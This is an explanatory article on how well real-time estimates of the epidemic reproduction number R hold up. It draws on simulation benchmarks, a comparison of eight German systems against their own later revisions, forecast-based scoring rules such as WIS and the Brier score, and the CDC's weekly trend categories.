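How much this matters in practice depends on how fast the true R changes. Steyn and Parag applied the same estimators to the COVID-19 outbreak that began in Auckland, New Zealand, in August 2021. Almost all the weight went to a two-day window, far shorter than the usual seven days. But they had first smoothed the case counts with a five-day moving average, which makes neighbouring days more alike and may have favoured short windows.

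On 13 September the New Zealand government announced that it would relax restrictions on 21 September, because they had brought R "down to consistently below one". On the same day, the central estimates from both averaged versions rose above 1. Default EpiFilter's central estimate rose above 1 on 20 September and default EpiEstim's on 30 September. Cases kept rising until mid-November. Averaging gave an earlier warning, but it was uncertain, because the 95% intervals of the averaged versions were not entirely above 1 until 30 September, one day before those of the default versions.

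The date of the warning also depended on other choices. In an earlier version of the study, which Steyn and Parag posted in October 2024, the averaged central estimates rose above 1 on 20 September, a week later than in the published version. One difference is that the earlier version assumed a mean serial interval of 6.5 days, while the published version assumed 5.0 days. Since nobody knows Auckland's true R, we cannot tell from the case data which version had better coverage.

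### Estimates for the latest week

An estimator can do well on past dates and badly on the most recent ones, which matter most for a decision. *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference* (Sebastian and Minin, 2025) tested six models on both past and recent dates. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about how R changes over time. In a random walk, R takes independent steps, so a rise this week does not make another rise more likely. In integrated Brownian motion, the slope of R changes gradually, so a rise tends to continue. A Gaussian process model assumes that R has similar values at nearby times, and EpiNow2 makes the same assumption about changes in R. The other two models are a process that pulls R towards 1 and a smoother version of the random walk.

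The researchers generated 100 year-long outbreaks with a compartmental model and fitted models based on the renewal equation, so that no model exactly matched the process behind the data. For the real-time test, they gave each model the first ten weeks of one outbreak, then added one week at a time, keeping only the latest estimate. The table shows four of the six models. The last column gives the share of weeks in which the whole 95% interval was on the correct side of 1.

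| Model | Past dates: coverage | Interval width | Mean error | Latest week: coverage | Interval width | Mean error | Correct side of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 99.4% | 0.45 | 0.060 | 97.7% | 0.57 | 0.118 | 77.3% |
| Integrated Brownian motion | 93.8% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 93.2% | 0.50 | 0.119 | 84.1% |
| Gaussian process | 92.9% | 0.27 | 0.056 | 100% | 0.49 | 0.091 | 79.5% |
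| EpiNow2 | 97.1% | 0.22 | 0.038 | 100% | 0.72 | 0.106 | 72.7% |

EpiNow2 had the smallest error for past dates but the widest intervals for the latest week. The average error for the latest week was about 0.1 for every model, even though the simulation had no reporting delays.

The real-time percentages come from 44 weekly estimates of a single outbreak, so the gap between 93.2% and 100% coverage is only three weeks. The last column counts an inconclusive interval the same as a wrong one. EpiNow2's intervals always contained the true R, so in the 12 weeks it failed, they must have included 1 as well. Integrated Brownian motion's intervals were entirely on the correct side of 1 in five more weeks than EpiNow2's, but they missed the true R in three weeks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an inconclusive one.

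When Sebastian and Minin fitted the models to COVID-19 cases in California, the models gave similar estimates for Los Angeles County, which had many cases. By late November 2020, every model except EpiNow2 had a 95% interval above 1 for the county. The models differed more in San Francisco, which had far fewer cases.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a new estimator, ConvRt, against five others: EpiNow2, estimateR, EpiEstim, EpiLPS, and rtestim, which fits a piecewise curve to R. ConvRt first estimates daily infections from the reports and then fits a smooth curve to R, without Bayesian priors. The tests used six simulated epidemics. In four, R followed a simple mathematical curve, with sudden jumps in three of those four. The other two imitated an American influenza season, one with an irregular R and one with a smooth R. For past dates, ConvRt's average error was 15% to 68% lower than EpiNow2's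 in five epidemics and almost identical in the sixth. ConvRt ran in seconds, while EpiNow2 took between half an hour and a little over two hours.

For the real-time test, Goldwasser and colleagues refitted every method at the end of each of 18 successive weeks in each influenza simulation and checked the estimates for the last seven days. They measured calibration error as the average gap between stated and actual coverage, in percentage points, for six interval levels from 50% to 95%.

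| Method | Irregular R: mean error | Calibration error | Smooth R: mean error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvRt | 0.041 | 9 | 0.025 | 3 |
| EpiNow2 | 0.043 | 17 | 0.021 | 5 |
| *estimateR* | 0.072 | 57 | 0.042 | 51 |
| EpiEstim | 0.072 | 52 | 0.037 | 36 |
| EpiLPS | 0.065 | 58 | 0.030 | 47 |
| rtestim | 0.067 | 25 | 0.051 | 26 |

This measure doesn't distinguish between intervals that are too narrow and too wide, but the size of the score can help tell them apart. Intervals that always contained the true R would have a calibration error of 26, because the six stated levels average 74%. Scores well above 26, such as those for *estimateR*, EpiEstim and EpiLPS, therefore mean that the intervals were too narrow. The scores for rtestim are almost exactly what we would expect if its intervals nearly always contained the true value, so those intervals were probably much too wide.

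ConvRt's good scores depended on replacing its standard 95% intervals, which contained the true R only 51% of the time. ConvRt has little data for its latest estimates, so it steadies them by pulling the curve towards a flat line. This creates an error whenever R is changing, and the standard formula leaves out this error because it measures only noise. Goldwasser and colleagues instead set the width of the new intervals from past revisions, the differences between earlier real-time estimates and estimates for the same days made at least two weeks later. In one check, this cut the calibration error from 42 points to 4. The approach would also work with other estimators, but it assumes that future revisions will resemble past ones and that the later estimates are close to the truth.

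### Why the rankings change between simulations

The method of Cori and colleagues ranked first in the 2020 comparison, but EpiEstim, which implements it, was among the least accurate in 2026. The main reason is that Gostic and colleagues supplied infections on the day they happened, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues supplied delayed reports and did not correct EpiEstim's dates for the delay. In the epidemic where R oscillated, EpiEstim's average error for past dates was 0.30, compared with 0.03 for *estimateR*, which estimates infection dates before using EpiEstim. Much of EpiEstim's poor result therefore came from omitting a step that its users are expected to add.

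*estimateR* was more accurate than two existing packages in the scenarios tested in the paper that introduced it. Its poor real-time results in the 2026 benchmark by Goldwasser and colleagues are partly due to the benchmark's design. *estimateR* produces no estimate for the last five days, so they carried its latest value forward.

Estimators also perform better on simulations that share their assumptions. EpiFilter's default setting suited Steyn and Parag's random walk because they had generated the walk with the same setting. ConvRt assumes a smooth curve, and its intervals missed the true R around sudden jumps. Adding a step on the known date of the jump cut its average error in the simplest case from 0.016 to 0.002. An analyst who did this for a real lockdown would be assuming the date it took effect, which is often part of what the estimate is meant to establish.

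Chance can affect the rankings too. Goldwasser and colleagues ran each simulated epidemic only once, because EpiNow2 was slow and often failed to converge. Neighbouring days share most of their data, so the 126 daily estimates behind each real-time score contain much less information than 126 independent tests would.

None of these benchmarks reproduced all the reporting problems of a real epidemic. Sebastian and Minin left out reporting delays to isolate the effect of their assumptions about R. Goldwasser and colleagues included delays but used final counts and gave the methods that correct for delays the right delay distribution. Their results therefore exclude nowcasting errors.

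Changes in testing are even harder to allow for. If testing expands so that the share of infections found grows by 2% a day, and the generation interval is five days, R will appear about 10% too high for as long as the expansion lasts (1.02^5 = 1.10). Every estimator in these comparisons would make roughly this error unless it was given the changing share. Poor coverage in an idealised simulation is therefore stronger evidence than good coverage, because an interval that fails with complete data is unlikely to be reliable with incomplete data, while one that succeeds may still fail when testing changes.

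Some researchers simulate imperfect surveillance. *Interpreting epidemiological surveillance data*, a modelling study of the Indian city of Pune, varied the number of daily tests and the extent of contact tracing, then compared EpiEstim's output with the true R. *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number* used 9,000 simulated weekly series with few cases to study how random variation in reporting affects the estimates. If only one infection in ten is reported, the infection pressure calculated from those reports is noisy, but EpiEstim treats it as exact. These simulations can measure the effect of a known reporting problem, but during a real epidemic analysts may not discover the problem until after they have published the estimate.

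## Published estimates compared with later revisions

Archived estimates reflect problems that simulations leave out, such as unexpected reporting delays and analysts who change their methods partway through. If a research group publishes R every day and keeps every version, anyone can compare the estimate for 1 November that it published on 10 November with its January estimate for the same date.

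Reconstructing old estimates from today's data is less informative than examining the estimates published at the time. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* (2026) warns that tests on finalised data give a best case, because analysts at the time had fewer and less accurate reports. For example, an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of hospital admissions but takes a week to reach the surveillance system gives one week's warning.

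### How the German comparison worked

Brockhaus and colleagues collected the estimates that eight systems published for Germany between 1 October 2020 and 22 July 2021, a period with two full waves of infection. Five of the systems came from groups already mentioned: RKI, ETH Zurich, the Swiss Data Science Center (SDSC), the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research (HZI) and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, whose system was called epiforecasts. The other three were a system from the Technical University of Ilmenau, rtlive from the Jülich research centre, and globalrt, a dashboard that derived R from growth rates. Some systems ran for only part of the period.

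For each date, the researchers used the estimate that the same system published 70 days later as the consolidated estimate. Using 50 days instead made little difference. They wanted to know whether the estimates had temporal coherence, meaning that successive estimates for the same day differ by no more than their stated uncertainty allows. They calculated six measures, each as a function of how many days before publication the estimated date lay:

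- Coverage is the share of real-time 95% intervals that contained the consolidated point estimate.
- Interval width is the average distance between the ends of those intervals.
- Absolute revision is the average size of the change from the real-time to the consolidated estimate, in either direction.
- Signed revision is the average change with its direction, so upward and downward corrections cancel. A positive value means that estimates tended to rise.
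- The flip rate is the share of cases in which the two estimates were on opposite sides of 1.
- The flip rate with a tolerance band counts only changes from below 0.97 to above 1.03, or the reverse. A change from 0.99 to 1.01 is a flip by the previous measure but not by this one.

A 95% real-time interval should normally contain the consolidated estimate more than 95% of the time, because it has to allow for both the later revision and the error that remains after it. Suppose the total error has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the error remaining after 70 days has a standard deviation of 0.08. In a consistent model the variances add up, so the revisions have a standard deviation of √(0.10² − 0.08²), or 0.06. The 95% interval extends 0.196 on each side, more than three times that, and would contain the consolidated estimate about 99.9% of the time. Coverage of the consolidated estimate well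 below 95% is therefore a clear sign of overconfidence, but 95% coverage doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough to contain the true R 95% of the time.

### Results for the eight systems

| System | Coverage of real-time 95% intervals | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| globalrt | 100% | Very wide intervals |
| rtlive | About 95% | Very wide intervals; more than a third of recent estimates flipped across 1 |
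| epiforecasts | Near 95% for dates less than 4 or more than 14 days back, lower in between | Revisions continued even 20 days back |
| RKI | Almost 100% from 9 days back, lower for more recent dates | Recent values tended to rise later |
| ETH Zurich | 40% to 75% | Much higher coverage after January 2021 |
| SDSC | About 25%, and about 10% for values labelled as predictions | Very narrow intervals |
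| Ilmenau | 0% at 8 days back, almost 100% from 14 days back | Average revision of 0.31 at 8 days back |
| HZI | No intervals on its website | Hardly any revisions |

Estimates for the same number of days before publication are not quite comparable across systems. ETH Zurich assumed almost 11 days between infection and report, while Ilmenau assumed seven. An estimate for ten days before publication was therefore about as recent as ETH Zurich could produce, but Ilmenau had already had several days to revise its own.

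Ilmenau had the largest revisions because it made no correction for late reports and calculated R from a single day's cases. Its estimate for eight days back depended mainly on the previous day's count, which was far from complete. With R near 1, an average revision of about 0.31 would be expected if nearly a third of those cases were still missing. None of the intervals contained the consolidated estimate. Six days later, almost all of them did because the counts had stopped changing, though the intervals were hardly any wider.

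RKI used a nowcast to correct for late reports, but the correction was slightly too weak, so its estimates for recent dates tended to rise when revised. German media had noticed this by autumn 2020. RKI's intervals left out the Poisson noise, but later estimates contain the same noise as the original ones, so comparing the two is a lenient test of the intervals. Even so, the intervals for the most recent dates included the later estimates too rarely.

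HZI used the same incomplete counts as Ilmenau, but each HZI estimate drew on 16 days of data, so a few days of incomplete counts made little difference.

The revisions at SDSC came from smoothing the counts before estimating R. Late reports can't explain them, because SDSC used counts from Johns Hopkins University that rarely changed. SDSC took its intervals directly from EpiEstim, and they didn't account for these revisions. If the revisions followed a normal distribution centred on zero, SDSC would have needed intervals about six times as wide to raise coverage from 25% to 95%. The intervals for values labelled as predictions would have needed to be about 16 times as wide.

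ETH Zurich also smoothed the counts and used EpiEstim, and its intervals were at first similarly narrow. On 26 January 2021 it began to include uncertainty estimated by resampling the case data. This widened the intervals and raised their coverage considerably, without changing the point estimates. Huisman and colleagues found that the new procedure also made the first intervals for Switzerland agree much better with later ones, especially in October 2020, when high case numbers had made the old intervals very narrow.

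The remaining systems, epiforecasts, rtlive and globalrt, assumed that R changes gradually, so they tended to revise their latest values upwards when R was rising and downwards when it was falling. All three widened their intervals towards the present. The epiforecasts intervals were wide enough for the last few days but too narrow for dates between about four and fourteen days back, because the system treated the data it already had for those dates as more certain than they were. The rtlive system also used test counts, which changed more after publication than case counts did.

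### Why high coverage may not help a decision

The intervals from rtlive and globalrt nearly always included 1, so they rarely showed whether infections were growing or shrinking. More than a third of rtlive's latest point estimates had moved to the other side of 1 ten weeks later, whereas random guessing would be wrong about half the time. The tolerance band roughly halved the flip rates, so many of the flips were small changes near 1, but some were larger.

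A wide interval can still be useful. If the estimate of R is 1.1 with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.4, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that R is above 1 is 74%. A government might reasonably act on that, especially if hospitals were already close to full. An interval from 1.05 to 1.15 is weaker evidence of growth than it appears if coverage is only 25%, because the consolidated estimate will then be outside the interval three times out of four, and sometimes below 1. Brockhaus and colleagues tested only the 95% intervals, so their results don't show whether a stated probability of 74% would have been accurate.

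Officials could avoid most revisions by waiting, but infections would keep spreading in the meantime. Ilmenau's intervals became reliable guides to its consolidated estimates about 14 days after the date being estimated. With a generation interval of four days, infections would have passed through more than three further generations by then.

### Disagreement between systems

Some uncertainty remains even after every report has arrived. Brockhaus and colleagues compared the eight systems' estimates for April 2020 to June 2021, using the data available on 10 July 2021. The average difference between two systems was 0.15. It was smallest (0.03) between any two of epiforecasts, ETH Zurich and SDSC, and largest (0.32) between Ilmenau and HZI. R was mostly between 0.75 and 1.25, so 0.15 is almost a third of its usual range. Systems often disagreed about whether R was above 1. In October 2020,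 Bavarian politicians argued about restrictions after the state's governor had quoted one of two conflicting values.

To find the sources of the differences, the researchers reproduced each system's estimates and replaced its settings with common ones, step by step. They used the same RKI case data wherever possible, then a seven-day window for the methods that use windows, then an exponential generation interval with a mean of four days. Finally, they shifted the estimates in time to remove differences caused by the assumed delays and by whether a system estimated the instantaneous or the case reproduction number. After these steps, the average differences between pairs of systems ranged from 0.01 to 0.07.

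The last step makes the agreement look slightly better, because the researchers chose the shifts that brought the estimates closest to a common reference. But nearly all the shifts were close to what the systems' stated assumptions implied, so choosing them this way probably had little effect on the conclusion.

They also tried the reverse, starting with the method of Cori and colleagues under the common settings and changing one choice at a time. Changing the window or the generation interval altered the estimates more than switching to another group's statistical method did. The choice and preparation of case data mattered less.

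The window's length matters partly because reporting follows a weekly pattern. A seven-day window always contains two weekend days, but a four-day window can contain none, one or two, so its estimates rise and fall during the week. ETH Zurich and SDSC used windows of three and four days and had to smooth the counts first to prevent these swings.

The mean generation intervals ranged from 3.6 days at epiforecasts to 10.3 at HZI. If infections are growing by 2.5% a day, the formula for exponentially distributed generation intervals, R = 1 + rT, gives an R of 1.09 for a mean of 3.6 days and 1.26 for a mean of 10.3 days. To stop that growth, a government would have to prevent about 8% of transmission if R is 1.09 and about 21% if it is 1.26.

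Temporal coherence is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, as HZI's results also show. HZI's estimates were the most stable of the eight, but its real-time and consolidated values both used a long generation interval, which put them far from most of the others.

Better data don't necessarily remove this kind of disagreement. *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data* (2025) compares three methods on data from REACT-1, a study that tested random samples of people in England for the coronavirus. Because the samples were random, changes in the number of people seeking tests didn't distort the data. The methods gave very similar estimates of the share of people infected and similar growth rates, but their estimates of R, which require additional assumptions, differed more. Part of the difference came from one method's trailing window, which delayed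 its estimates by about a week.

In the German comparison, the widths of the intervals still differed after the point estimates had come close together. Systems that used the method of Cori and colleagues had narrower intervals than epiforecasts, rtlive and globalrt, partly because the method makes a Poisson assumption. Its intervals were so narrow that they were hard to distinguish from the line showing the point estimate, but they became about as wide as those from globalrt when Brockhaus and colleagues allowed for overdispersion.

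Milando and colleagues suggest that such disagreements could be a reason to combine several methods, as the CDC does with infectious disease forecasts. This would make decisions depend less on one group's choices. But Brockhaus and colleagues point out that the estimates usually come from the same data, so their errors aren't independent, and an average of eight can be much less precise than it looks. It is also unclear what such an average assumes. The midpoint between 1.09 and 1.26, about 1.17, would be correct only for a generation interval that neither group chose. Brockhaus and colleagues favour an approach that other researchers proposed for R0, which pools the evidence on the growth rate and on the generation interval separately before calculating a reproduction number.

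### Comparisons in other places

Most other comparisons rerun a method on data cut off at earlier dates instead of using archived publications. They show how the method would have performed, but they can miss mistakes analysts made at the time.

Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID-19 pandemic in Bavaria*, studied how changes in reporting delays affect estimates of R. The average delay from symptoms to report in Bavaria grew from 5.4 days in the second week of March 2020 to 8.8 days three weeks later. They estimated R as it would have appeared on each day from 17 March to 30 June and compared the results with estimates from the data available on 31 July. When their nowcast allowed for both changing delays and overdispersion, more than 90% of the 95% intervals for R contained the later estimate. Assuming constant delays biased the estimates. In a simulation with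 changing delays, it also reduced the coverage of the intervals for nowcast case counts from 95% to 53%.

The good result for R applies only to dates at least ten days in the past. The researchers estimated the case reproduction number, which depends on later infections, and published no value until about 95% of those infections could have occurred. This delay excluded the most recent days, for which the German systems performed worst. *Near real-time surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic with incomplete data* (2022) describes a similar comparison for two Spanish regions in March and April 2020, where analysts also had to fill in missing symptom dates.

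Lison, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number*, tested several procedures on Swiss hospital data from the first two waves of COVID-19. Estimates of R for dates less than a week back depended mainly on how each model assumed that R or case numbers would develop. One procedure completed the recent counts with a nowcast that assumed level case numbers, then estimated R from them. This pulled the latest estimates towards 1, even though the second step assumed that R would stay at its current level. A generative model, which did both steps together, kept R near its recent value. The two procedures mostly agreed for dates at least two weeks back.

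Estimates that are pulled towards 1 are a particular problem for decisions about restrictions, because they make both growth and decline look weaker than they are. Assuming that R stays at its recent value avoids this but misses turning points. In simulations in which R fell from 2 to 0.8, the generative model's average error score around the peak of the wave was 0.37 for the latest week. This score combines the error of the estimate with the width of its intervals, and lower is better. The score fell to 0.09 with one more week of data and to 0.06 with two.

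Lison and colleagues chose not to score the Swiss estimates of R against later ones, because R can't be observed and the later estimates are uncertain too. Instead, they scored nowcasts of the number of hospital patients by date of symptom onset, a number that later records largely settle. Their objection to treating consolidated estimates as the truth is reasonable, but it matters less for the German comparison, which checked whether each system's estimates were consistent with its own later ones. A 95% interval is misleading if it misses the same system's later estimate three times out of four, whatever the true R was.

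Later comparisons have also found intervals that were too narrow. Goldwasser and colleagues reran EpiNow2, the software behind the CDC's influenza estimates, for each week of the 2023/24 season. Its 95% intervals contained its own end-of-season estimates only 76% of the time. At the end of December 2023, its estimate of R was 1.1, while the later estimate was about 0.9. A week later it had overcorrected to below 0.8. The intervals from their own method, ConvRt, contained its later estimates 96% of the time. This was partly by design, since ConvRt sets the width of its intervals from past revisions, and this comparison measures future revisions.

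A study of Hong Kong's 2022 epidemic shows that past errors aren't always a reliable guide to future ones. In *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that estimates of R from recent cases were too low and needed another 7 to 14 days of data to stabilize. To correct this, they forecast cases for the next two weeks, added the forecasts to the real counts, and estimated R from the extended series. The missing data then affected only dates later than the ones they wanted to estimate.

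The test covered July to December 2022 and used estimates from the end of the wave as the reference. With forecasts, the typical error (the root mean square) for the current day and the following week was 0.148, compared with 0.258 when leaving out the last seven days and carrying the previous value forward. The forecasts made the estimates considerably more accurate, although an error of 0.15 is still large when R is near 1.

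The intervals did less well, with only 74% of the 90% intervals for R containing the later estimate in the test period. Xiong and colleagues had set the interval widths from recent forecast errors, using a procedure that gave at least 95% coverage for 95% intervals in the data from February to May. The test period had no surge as rapid as the one in February, so an unusually fast wave can't explain the shortfall. The researchers recommend recalibrating the intervals with local data before using the method in practice.

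Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, compared estimates of growth rates, rather than R, in 15 reports that New Zealand health officials received from June to October 2025 with estimates from the complete data for the season. For COVID-19 cases, the original and later 95% intervals overlapped. Overlap is a weaker test than coverage. For example, intervals of −3% to 1% and 0% to 4% a day overlap, but neither contains the other's midpoint, and one midpoint indicates a shrinking epidemic while the other indicates a growing one. The intervals were also wide because daily cases peaked at only about 28.

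The largest errors for COVID-19 cases came in late July, when the reports showed a faster decline than the final data did. Growth had briefly picked up just as late reporting was making the latest counts too low. To separate the two causes, Plank and colleagues refitted the model to the final counts, cut off at the original dates, and confirmed that the incomplete data had biased the estimates downwards.

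For COVID-19 hospital admissions, by contrast, the original estimates were too high in most reports, probably because officials later decided that some patients had been admitted for other reasons. A nowcast that assumed that revisions could only raise the counts would have made this error worse. The figures for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) changed much less, and the estimates were closer to the later ones. These estimates were least accurate near the peaks, where they indicated that admissions were still rising.

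Plank and colleagues could not correct for revisions during the 2025 season because they had only one version of the data from earlier years, with no record of how the counts had changed. They will be able to use the 15 weekly versions they saved in 2025 to estimate the usual revisions in future seasons.

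## Scoring estimates by the forecasts they imply

Comparing an estimate of R with its later version cannot reveal an error that both share. Researchers can instead check the estimate against observable data by using it to forecast case counts, then scoring the forecast against the counts later reported.

Milando and colleagues suggest forecasting one generation ahead. Suppose the generation interval is always four days, today's count is 1,000 cases, and the estimate of R is 1.1 with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. The forecast for four days from now is 1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100 cases. Uncertainty about R alone gives a 95% interval of 1,000 to 1,200. The count also varies by chance, and adding Poisson noise widens the interval to about 980 to 1,220. The 50% interval is about 1,060 to 1,140.

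A short horizon makes the score easier to interpret. If a four-week forecast fails, the estimate may have been wrong, or R may have changed afterwards, perhaps because the government reacted to the forecast. A change in R hardly affects a four-day forecast, because most people in the next four days' case reports caught the disease before the analyst made the forecast. For the same reason, a good score on a four-day forecast is mainly evidence that the estimate was right for the recent past, and is little guide to the weeks that a decision will affect.

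### Three scoring rules

Coverage alone is a poor basis for comparing forecasts, since very wide intervals nearly always pass. The interval score combines an interval's width with the size of any miss. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, give the standard formula. For an interval from l to u with stated coverage 1 − α,

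interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the interval to the observed count),

where the distance is zero if the count falls inside. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each case outside the interval adds 40 points. If 1,150 cases arrive, the interval from 980 to 1,220 scores 240, which is just its width. If 1,230 arrive, it scores 240 + 40 × 10, or 640. An overconfident interval from 1,080 to 1,120 would score only 40 if the count fell inside it, but with 1,150 cases it scores 40 + 40 × 30, or 1,240.

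The factor of 40 rewards forecasters for reporting the interval they believe. Raising the upper end by one case always adds one point to the score and removes 40 whenever the count turns out higher, so it lowers the expected score only if the probability of a higher count is above 1/40, or 2.5%. The same holds at the lower end, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by leaving 2.5% on each side, as a 95% interval should. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can't improve their expected result by stating something other than what they believe.

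The weighted interval score, or WIS, combines several intervals with the median m. For K intervals and an observed count y,

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × interval score) ] / (K + ½).

With 1,150 cases, the example forecast scores as follows:

| Part of the forecast | Error or interval score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 1,100 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 50% interval, 1,060 to 1,140 | 80 + 4 × 10 = 120 | 0.25 | 30 |
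| 95% interval, 980 to 1,220 | 240 | 0.025 | 6 |

The contributions add up to 61, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 24.4. A forecast of 1,100 with no interval would score 50, its absolute error. The overconfident forecast, with a 50% interval from 1,093 to 1,107, would score 41. Some studies use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the same idea to the whole forecast distribution.

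Large epidemics produce large scores, so evaluators often divide a model's WIS by that of a baseline that repeats the latest count, which is the forecast that R = 1 implies. A relative WIS below 1 means the model did better than this baseline.

The Brier score applies to events that either happen or don't, such as growth in infections. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines it as the average of (o − p)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% probability of growth scores 0.04 if infections grow and 0.64 if they don't. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. This score is proper too. If the real chance of growth is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for one who says 90%.

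### Who has scored R this way

Milando and colleagues reported in January 2026 on a three-day workshop of researchers and public health staff held in September 2024. The participants found no agreed metrics for evaluating estimates of R. Most earlier comparisons between methods had relied on looking at charts. Because the true R is unknown, the participants proposed scoring the forecasts that the estimates imply, or the case counts that many estimators produce while estimating R. They knew of no published evaluation of R estimates that had used forecasts.

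Parts of the idea were already in use. Steyn and Parag had weighted smoothing windows by how well each predicted the next day's cases. epiforecasts' *Forecast Cases Using Reproduction Numbers* documents software that forecasts cases from a series of R estimates and scores the result. *Machine Learning and Probabilistic Approaches for Forecasting COVID-19 Transmission and Cases*, a 2025 study, forecast both R and cases with machine learning models and scored the forecasts by percentage agreement, the smaller of the forecast and reference values divided by the larger. This is a weak test when R is near 1, because a forecast of 1.05 has 90% agreement with a later estimate of 0.95, although one means growth and the other decline. The measure also ignores stated uncertainty.

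*Other methods*, a web page comparing R estimators, comes closer to the workshop's proposal by scoring several packages on reported cases, using calibration and CRPS. EpiFilter generally did best, partly because its assumptions about noise in the counts matched the data. Scores of this kind depend on the assumed noise as well as on R, so an estimator could get R exactly right and still score badly because it assumed Poisson noise in overdispersed counts.

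*Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater* checked estimates of R in two ways for three Swiss catchments in the winter of 2023/24. It extended the recent trend in R to forecast virus concentrations up to 14 days ahead and compared the forecasts with later measurements. It also compared same-week estimates of R with later ones. On 87% to 100% of dates, depending on the virus and place, the same-week 95% interval contained the later median.

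The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has made a similar comparison for its own published estimates. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, the method in use as of June 2026 predicted emergency visits one week ahead in the 2024–25 season at least as well as the EpiNow2 estimates the agency had published. One week is at least two generations of infection, since the agency assumes mean intervals of 3.5 days for influenza and 2.9 days for COVID-19. Epistorm, the research centre that sponsored the workshop, has begun to publish tests of R packages on simulated data and lists scoring nowcasts and forecasts as a possible later step.

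### Errors that cancel

A forecast can be right even if the R behind it is wrong. Suppose cases are growing by 5% a day. With exponentially distributed generation intervals, R = 1 + rT, where r is the daily growth rate and T is the mean generation interval. A research group that assumes a mean of 4 days gets an R of 1.20, while one that assumes 10.3 days, as HZI did in Germany, gets about 1.52. When each group puts its R back into the renewal equation with its own generation interval, both forecast growth of 5% a day, or 42% in a week, because the second group's longer generation interval offsets its higher R. Since the forecasts are identical, they get the same score whatever happens next.

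This is harmless if the government only wants to know whether cases will rise and how fast. It matters if the government also wants to know how much it must cut transmission to stop growth, which is 17% if R is 1.20 but 34% if it is 1.52. A restriction that prevents a quarter of transmission would lower R to 0.90 in the first case, and infections would shrink by about 2.5% a day. In the second case, R would fall only to 1.14, and infections would keep growing by about 1.3% a day.

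Counts from after the restriction would distinguish the two forecasts only if other evidence showed that the restriction had prevented a quarter of transmission. Otherwise the second group could conclude that its R was right and the restriction had worked better than expected. CDC's *Rt*, a chapter of the agency's modelling handbook, recommends R for judging where an epidemic is heading and for assessing interventions, but good forecast scores support the first use much more than the second.

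A forecast of reported cases can score well even when the R estimate behind it is on the wrong side of 1, because a change in testing can bias both the estimate and the later case counts in the same direction. Suppose the true R is 0.95, but expanding testing makes it look like 1.05. The analyst forecasts a rise in reported cases, and they do rise for as long as testing keeps expanding, even though infections are falling.

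The CDC reduces this problem by estimating R from emergency department visits. It considers the share of infections that lead to a visit more stable than the share that lead to a positive test. A more severe variant or a change in access to care could still alter the share that lead to a visit.

### The CDC's trend categories

The CDC publishes weekly trends for COVID-19, influenza and RSV. Its model jointly fits smooth curves to daily emergency visits in all of a state's counties, corrects recent counts for late reports, and forecasts visits for the next two weeks. Analysts then shift the curve back by the average delay from infection to visit and apply the renewal equation to estimate R. For COVID-19 the delay averages about eight days, half before symptoms and half after, so today's estimate of R depends on a forecast of visits about eight days from now.

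The model gives a distribution of possible values for R, and the share of that distribution above 1 determines the category:

| Probability that R is above 1 | Published trend |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | Growing |
| 75% to 90% | Likely growing |
| 25% to 75% | Not changing |
| 10% to 25% | Likely declining |
| Below 10% | Declining |

The CDC's middle label, "not changing", is misleading because it can describe either an epidemic that is nearly level or one whose direction is unclear. In November 2025, The Sick Times' *National COVID-19 trends, November 18* (2025) reported that the CDC had given this label to a national probability of growth of 56.23%. An R estimate of 1.1 with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.4 also counts as "not changing", although infections would nearly double in four weeks if R were 1.1 and each generation lasted four days. An estimate of 1.01 with a standard deviation of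 0.005 would count as "growing", although at that R infections would rise by only 7% in the same period. The cut-offs also treat growth and decline symmetrically, whereas the best probability at which to act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Reporting outages can look like a fall in infections. The CDC checks total emergency visits for signs that hospitals have stopped or started reporting. Analysts may then drop one or two anomalous values, exclude some hospitals, or withhold the estimate for that area until the problem is fixed. To account for smaller fluctuations, the model measures visits for each disease relative to all other visits. The agency also withholds an estimate if a disease caused no visits on more than 20% of days in the past eight weeks, or if the model fails its reliability checks. Milando and colleagues consider outages most damaging when they last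 more than a few days and affect many areas. They suggest models that use several data sources, so that one can fill in for another, but note that such models can go wrong when the sources disagree for a long time.

The categories can be tested for calibration because the CDC archives its trends, probabilities and R values for COVID-19 and influenza weekly. A researcher would take each probability as first published, use the final data to decide whether infections had been growing, and check whether growth in each category was as common as the probabilities implied. The Brier score would summarise the results for all categories.

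A rise in visits about eight days later is an imperfect sign that infections grew, because when R is close to 1, visits can fall by chance while infections grow. This noise makes even perfect probabilities look overconfident. The test would be fairer if the forecast were about visits rather than infections, or if the researcher smoothed the final counts first.

If 50 independent estimates each gave an 80% probability of growth, growth in anywhere from 35 to 45 of them would be unsurprising. Estimates for 50 states in one week amount to a much smaller sample, because a winter wave reaches most states at about the same time. A convincing test would therefore need several seasons. It would also miss estimates withheld during outages, which may be from the weeks when the model does worst. Results from before the 2026 change of method would not necessarily apply to later estimates.

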